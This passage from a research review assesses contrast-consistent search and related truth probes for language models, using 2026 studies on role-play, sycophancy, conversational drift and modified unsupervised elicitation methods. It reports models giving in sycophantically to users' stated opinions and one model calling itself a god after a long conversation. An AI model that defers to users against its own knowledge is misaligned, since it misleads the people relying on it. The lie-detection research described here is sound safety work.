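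In an informal poll, five of the DeepMind researchers were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful in implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These figures express the researchers' judgement and add no evidence of their own. But the difference between them shows that the group thought a better method in the same family had a real chance of helping.

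Farquhar and colleagues also describe what would change their minds. One possibility is a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, which they find moderately plausible. Another is a loss function whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The last is an objective way to tell whether the features a method has found include that knowledge. They report trying and failing to think of a property specific to an agent's own knowledge.

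### The human simulator without human labels

This is again the problem of the human simulator, a reporter that answers with what a person would believe. In the original version of the problem, training on human labels rewards such a reporter, even when it copies people's mistakes. CCS doesn't use labels, so its training doesn't reward this. That is an advantage over supervised training, and one of the main reasons Burns was interested in unsupervised methods.

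Even without labels, human opinion enters through the language model, which learned from text that people wrote. A person's coherent beliefs satisfy the consistency loss as well as the truth does, and testing against answers that people consider correct can't distinguish the two. Leaving out labels therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity they created in the original problem.

One response to Burns argued that how simply the network represents the truth matters more than the use of labels. If truth lies along a single direction, but working out what would look true to a person takes a complicated calculation, then a linear probe can read the first and not the second, with or without labels. This argument is sound if its premise holds, but a simulated opinion may also have a simple representation. Chen and colleagues could read a user's wrong answer using linear probes trained on the attention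 heads that carry the user's stated opinion.

### Truth probes on a model that plays a character

Several studies from 2026 test whether a truth probe still tracks the truth when a model plays a character who rejects it. Nearly all of these probes are supervised, so a success shows that the activations contain a usable direction, but not that CCS would find it.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of an era. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed. One of Charles Darwin's was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They wrote another 120 false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. They trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements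 and rescaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

Prompting alone made Llama identify as the character every time, but barely changed what the probe classified as true. The researchers also trained models to play the characters, first by fine-tuning them on 300 answers in the character's voice. They then used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which trains the model to prefer responses that fit a written description of the character and then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more broadly. The table shows how far the false beliefs moved toward "true" and how often Llama stood by a false claim when challenged.

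| Training | Shift in Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in Qwen 3 8B | False claims Llama defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% |

The last row uses different statements from the other rows. Its shifts are for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, and its defence rate covers a wider range of false claims. So the rows don't show precisely how much more one kind of training changes a model than another.

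The first row suggests that a model's belief can be separated from a character's, since a model can speak fluently as Darwin while a probe still classifies Darwin's errors as mostly false. The separation is incomplete, because every way of inducing a character lowered scores less for falsehoods the character believed than for matched falsehoods. The falsehoods the character believed also scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, closer to the middle of the scale than to 0. Nearly all of that score was present before fine-tuning, probably because historical errors are more plausible than ordinary false statements.

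Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. The rate was about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% for those one standard deviation above. This relationship is weak, but it links the probe to the model's behaviour. After Open Character Training, Llama denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often, so training a model to play a character can change more than its style of speech if the training goes deep enough.

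In that study, the researchers wrote or chose the statements for the probes to score. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used the models' own answers instead. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They defined the model's default belief as what the assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and asked whether probes follow that belief or the character's.

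A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which prompt came before them. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then tested cases where the true answer conflicted with something else a probe might be tracking. In one, the prompt included a character's private false belief, such as Nora's belief that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express it. In another, they prompted the model to answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer had them.

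The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on a scale where 1 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Private false belief | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
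| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two columns help explain why a probe sometimes seems to report a character's belief. Some of the older probes were entirely unaffected by Nora's private belief, yet all four in the table ranked a wrong answer that followed an instruction above a right one that broke it. A prompt that instructs the model to be a flat-earther also specifies, in effect, which answers to give. A probe that gives the flat-earther's answers may therefore be tracking whether answers follow the prompt, without any representation of what a flat-earther believes. The tests with Alice are similarly ambiguous, since agreeing with her was arguably the appropriate way to complete some of the prompts.

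The new probe did well because von Klinski and colleagues added training questions where the prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, and labelled the answers by whether they were true. They designed this training to pass the tests in the last two columns. The 0.976 with the character prompt is more impressive because the training data included no characters of this kind. On the newest model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for other influences but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so something the researchers have not yet identified must also affect it.

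This is strong evidence that a linear probe can separate a model's default belief from that of a wildly misinformed character. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that worried Burns's critics, that a probe might find the opinion of a simulated educated person. The researchers discarded every question the assistant answered wrongly, so the default belief always matched both the facts and what an educated person would say. A perfect simulator of an educated person would therefore have passed every test. The default belief also belongs to the assistant, which is itself a character that developers trained the model to play. Farquhar and colleagues remark that a language model made up only of simulated characters is even less likely to store its "own" knowledge in a special way.

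### Directions that reverse during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a direction that separates true from false answers at the start of a conversation sometimes separates them the wrong way round by the end. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They trained supervised probes on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, then replayed written conversations to the model and applied the probes to questions asked afterwards.

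A short prompt announcing "opposite day", with examples of reversed answers, flipped a simple version of the probe. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, to train a probe that gave the right answer with or without them. The improved probe still flipped on questions about the topic of a conversation, though its results on unrelated facts stayed roughly the same. One such conversation led the model to claim to be conscious. In another, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

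The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the conversation about chakras, its accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one on consciousness, because the "factual" answer to whether a model has experiences is open to dispute.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less after science-fiction stories, where the model had written about strange ideas without speaking as someone who held them. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter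 version, so it may grow with a model's ability to adapt to context.

They also trained CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly with no conversation in the prompt. After a long conversation, these probes often scored at or below chance on questions about its topic. Unlike the supervised probes, they also often fell below chance on general facts unrelated to the conversation.

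These reversals are hard to reconcile with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The two groups used different models and questions. They also read the activations at different points, though Sturgeon's group found little change when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. A more important difference may be that in the replayed conversations the model had already made several claims on the topic, whereas a prompt telling it to be Darwin contains no such record. Von Klinski and colleagues likewise used prompts with a single question and suggest longer conversations as future work. Until someone varies these conditions within one experiment, the stability of truth directions under simple role-play is not good evidence that they are stable in long conversations.

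### Truth probes on sycophantic answers

A user's opinion is a subtler influence than a flat-earther prompt, because the model remains the ordinary assistant. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for other kinds of truth can detect when a model gives in to its user. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using statements that were true by definition, in fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics.

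To test sycophancy, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions with nothing added and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding the user's preferred answer and a short biography claiming expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics. Each pair of examples had the same question and biography, but the user preferred a different answer in each. The model had switched to the user's answer in one example and kept its own in the other.

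Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophancy, barely above chance. Probes trained on sycophantic answers classified new ones almost perfectly but didn't transfer to the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the data did well on both. So one direction covers both, but training on ordinary facts doesn't find it even with correct labels, which CCS doesn't use.

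Training a model to be an assistant seems to make this worse. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in Llama models without assistant training, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter assistant model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in how models represent sycophancy may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic.

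The low transfer fits either explanation of sycophancy given earlier. The model may still represent its first answer as true, somewhere an ordinary truth probe doesn't measure, or it may have taken the expert's claim as evidence, in which case the probe correctly detects no lie. The near-perfect probe trained on sycophancy shows that the activations differ when the model gives in. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the difference could reflect deference to the user rather than a representation of the answer as false.

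Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a model handles a stated opinion separately from retrieving its own answer. The early attention heads that carry the user's opinion strongly encode the user's option but not the correct one. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads. The same heads were involved when the user described an answer without using any of its words, which suggests that they carry more than a copied word.

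This partly provides the first demonstration that would change the DeepMind researchers' minds, because it shows that somebody else's opinion and the model's own answer are in different parts of the network. But the opinion was in the prompt, so the experimenters knew what to look for. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", without proposing an answer, a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. Switching off the opinion heads also only restores the answer the model would have given without the user's opinion, and that answer may itself be a common human misconception.

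## Modified methods and how they did on harder data

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tends to find whatever property is most prominent in the activations, so researchers have tried to make truth more prominent or competing properties less prominent. Some remove distracting features before training the probe. Others reward additional properties of truth, combine many probes, or add labelled examples. Several of these changes helped on the tests that motivated them, but no method was reliable in a 2026 comparison on harder data.

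### Normalising within clusters

Ordinary normalisation doesn't remove a character's opinion, because the opinion changes from one question to the next. Laurito and colleagues therefore proposed cluster normalisation, which sorts the questions into groups where the opinion is the same before normalising. The sorting doesn't require knowing what the opinions are.

The researcher averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters the averages. Both texts in a pair contain the same film review and opinion, so averaging preserves that information. The texts differ in their answer word and in whether they are true, and averaging should mostly cancel these differences. Within each cluster, the researcher then normalises the activations for the "yes" texts and the "no" texts separately and trains a CCS or PCA probe on the results.

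In the toy model described earlier, the two normalised activations in a pair differ by $a\,t_i\,u + b\,o_i\,v$, where the first term represents truth and the second represents Alice's opinion. If the reviews that Alice calls positive form one cluster, $o_i$ is always 1 there, so the opinion term is the fixed vector $bv$ and normalisation removes it. In the other cluster, the term is always $-bv$, so normalisation removes it too.

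The table shows average accuracy in percent on Mistral-7B.

| Test | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

CCS closed well over half of the gap to the supervised probe in both tests. The PCA probe gained 30 points with the random words but only one point with Alice's opinion, a difference that Laurito and colleagues don't explain. They normalised the test questions in the ordinary way, because new questions might not belong to any cluster found in training, so the improvement comes from a better direction rather than cleaner test data. Across six models, clustering usually helped, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. On Phi-2, it made the results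 with Alice's opinion worse.

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but say it may need further investigation. The assumption could easily fail, because both texts contain the review and the model may represent the review as positive whichever answer follows. If this representation were prominent enough to form clusters, one cluster would contain only reviews whose correct answer is "positive". Normalising within that cluster would remove the information about the correct answer, along with everything else its questions share.

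Cluster normalisation can also remove truth when Alice is well informed. Suppose that she is right about a fraction $q$ of the questions, equally often for both answers, and that the clusters match her opinions exactly. In the toy model, the variance of the truth signal after normalisation is

$$4q(1-q)\,a^2$$

When Alice is right half the time, this is $a^2$, so nothing is lost. It falls to $0.64a^2$ if she is right 80% of the time, to $0.19a^2$ at 95%, and to zero if she is always right. Both tests in the table used random distractions, which is the most favourable case. Opinions in real text are usually more accurate than chance, so removing them would also remove some of the truth.

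The method barely changed the results with Professor Smith and the instruction to avoid common myths. CCS accuracy with the three prompts changed by at most one point, and PCA accuracy didn't change. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the method removes distractions but does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

It also did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on the maths problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, where a professor endorses one of two solutions. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem, whereas Alice only says "positive" or "negative", which gives a clustering algorithm two obvious groups. The algorithm could group the maths problems usefully only if the activations prominently represented which solution the professor's number matches.

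### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tried to improve the training objective instead. A statement doesn't become more or less true when someone rewords it, so a truth probe should give paraphrases similar scores. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, rewards this along with three other properties. It looks for the direction $w$ of length one that maximises

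$$w^\top\left(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)w$$

Each $A$ is a matrix computed from the activations, and the four weights set how much each property counts. The confidence term rewards variation between questions, after averaging over the paraphrases of each one. The invariance term penalises variation among those paraphrases. The consistency term rewards opposite scores for the two texts in a contrast pair. The last term, which is optional, rewards distance between the average true text and the average false text on questions with known answers.

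Standard linear algebra gives the exact solution, as in the eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. The PCA probe is a special case that weights confidence and consistency equally and omits the other terms.

Paraphrase invariance should help against probes that respond to wording, but it offers no obvious protection against a probe that tracks Alice's opinion, because rewording the question doesn't change her opinion.

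EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the models from Mallen and colleagues, again training probes on easy questions with "Alice" and testing them on harder questions with "Bob". The best settings scored 0.648 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged over all layers with the questions in a fixed format. The supervised term alone scored 0.63, and the PCA probe scored 0.611. This small advantage is probably overstated, because it comes from picking the best of many settings after seeing their test scores.

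The best settings all included the confidence term and left out the consistency term. Including the consistency term lowered the average score across layers. Rewarding variance turned out to be important, although the researchers had suspected it would be useless because it had no principled connection to truth. Paraphrase invariance was slightly useful at most. EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". The test may have been somewhat unfair to the method, since the probes read activations at the answer word, a position the models' fine-tuning had not covered. EleutherAI also thinks paraphrase invariance may work better in more capable models.

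### Truth against more prominent features

Canavan and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks are too easy for unsupervised methods. Truth is usually their most prominent feature, about half of the statements are true, and every question has an answer. Each of the researchers' own datasets lacks one of these properties.

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, the PCA probe, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and several methods that use the model's output. For the probes, they used the layer where CCS did best on unaltered maths problems, and they used labels to decide which side of each unsupervised probe meant "true". A real user would not have this help, but it makes a badly chosen layer or sign an unlikely explanation for the failures.

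In the tests of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, the professor's endorsement lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points, much more than extra punctuation or a changed tense did. The researchers assigned all three features at random, so the difference can't come from one being more informative than another.

The second comparison used two naturally occurring features of the political claims in the LIAR dataset, factual correctness and political stance, whose labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about stance, every method's answers matched stance better than correctness. This was still true when the prompt asked about correctness, except for ensembles of PCA probes.

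A third dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting (explained below) matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better.

The LIAR result may overstate how much political leaning keeps the probes from detecting truth. A reader can often recognise a left-wing claim from its wording, but judging whether it is correct may require facts that an eight-billion-parameter model lacks.

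### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportion of correct solutions in the maths training set. As explained earlier, normalisation should remove truth along with the answer word if the training solutions are all correct or all wrong. As expected, CCS and the PCA probe did much worse when every solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

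The researchers don't explain this asymmetry. Perhaps the model represents some wrong solutions as much more wrong than others, which would leave variation along the truth direction even after normalisation. A user without labels couldn't tell which of the two situations applied.

Another test examined whether the methods are less confident when a question has no correct answer. It used the larger Llama 3.1 70B and mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as whether the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to liberty. Ideally, correct maths solutions would get very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and value judgements something in between. Let $G$ be the scores for the maths and $P$ the scores for the value judgements, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. The measure of relative confidence is

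$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Relative confidence is 1 if every value judgement gets the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means the variance for value judgements is still two-thirds of that for maths. Some methods scored over 0.8 at separating correct from incorrect maths solutions, where 0.5 is chance, but no unsupervised method, and none that relied on easy labelled questions, reached a relative confidence of 0.6.

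CCS mistakenly separated the maths questions from the political ones, which makes the last term in the denominator large. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of questions is unrealistic and makes that mistake more likely. Bootstrapped prompting was good at the maths but ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

These results weaken Burns's suggestion for identifying a model's own belief by its confidence on questions where people have no opinion. A method can give confident answers even when there is no fact to know, so confidence on hard questions is not good evidence that the method has found knowledge.

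### Ensembles and easy labelled questions

Canavan and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the probes. The first trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. They hoped CCS would find features that matter for the target task and the labels would exclude irrelevant ones.

The labels can rule out a probe that tracks only political leaning, since it would be useless for comparing numbers, but not a direction that responds to truth in number comparisons and to leaning in political claims. In practice, the mixed probe still followed political leaning when the question was about truth. It was also among the methods that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better and stayed below 0.6 on relative confidence.

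The second idea is to combine many directions, in the hope that some track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. Canavan and colleagues used 128 or 256 directions, chosen at random or taken from the top PCA components, and tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting adds the directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the training questions. This procedure has no particular connection to truth, so if most of the directions respond more strongly to an opinion than to truth, making them agree will tend to reinforce the opinion.

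The other approach weights each direction by how well it separates true from false number comparisons. The weights grow exponentially with this score, so a direction that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores at chance.

Ensembles of PCA components avoided the political feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature on Civil Comments. The researchers needed labels to find out which distractions ensembling helps against. Rescaling the directions to have equal variance, so that the strongest ones wouldn't dominate, lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor.

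### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, uses a model's predictions instead of a probe. It labels a whole set of questions and looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For a labelled dataset $D$, the score to maximise is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

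where $x_i$ is a question with a proposed answer, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It repeatedly picks an example, assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

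"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy logical consistency. Mutual predictability does exclude arbitrary labellings, because a model can't predict labels that follow no pattern it recognises. In one test, the preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing because nothing about the task suggested this preference.

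However, an opinion in the prompt can be very easy to predict. Suppose Alice comments on each of 100 questions. If the other labels follow her opinion, the model might give the next matching label a probability of 0.99. If they follow the truth, it might give the correct label a probability of 0.85, because judging truth is harder than reading what Alice said. Over the 100 questions, the natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −1 for Alice's labels and about −16 for the true labels, so Alice's labels score higher. Her labels also contain no contradictions if she endorses only one answer to each question.

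Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, study a closely related objective, the joint probability of all the answers under the pretrained model. They prove that, when some labels are available, the guaranteed accuracy depends on how probable the model finds the full set of correct answers. The most probable set can differ from the individually most popular answers. In their example, mustard is the most popular choice for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. The joint objective selects mayonnaise for both, because 30% of people choose that. It could similarly select a minority doctrine whose claims predict one another well.

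Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in 2026 that a much simpler procedure, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, does nearly as well on the same datasets as training on correct labels. The model first labels some questions without examples. The researcher then puts a selection of these labelled questions into the prompt as examples, has the model label new questions, and repeats. In each round the model favours labels that are probable given the earlier ones, so the procedure tends to increase mutual predictability without calculating it.

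Bootstrapping with contradictions removed between rounds closed 83–100% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. Randomly labelled examples alone closed 53–93% of the gap, so much of the improvement on these benchmarks requires no information about which answers are correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that the consistency rule in both studies grouped TruthfulQA answers by their correct labels, which can inflate accuracy. The 91% reported earlier for internal coherence maximisation may be too high for this reason. When they ran that method on the Alpaca data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, and a user without the correct labels wouldn't have known when to stop.

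They warn that such methods may fail when a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong. On LIAR, bootstrapped prompting did follow political leaning when the prompt asked about correctness. They also tried a probe based on mutual predictability, which performed about as well as CCS. They reason that in a probe, this objective also rewards large separations between the two groups, much like the confidence loss, so it wouldn't remove the probe's tendency to pick up prominent features.

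### Training on cases where truth and instructions conflict

Another fix is to train a supervised probe on data that includes labelled examples in which the prompt calls for a false answer, which helps the probe separate truth from obedience to the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues did this with the probes described earlier.

In some long conversations, the probe from Lampinen and colleagues still reversed, even though they had chosen its layer partly by its performance on such conversations. The reversal began at the layer where truth first became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later layers. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation about consciousness instead of receiving a script.
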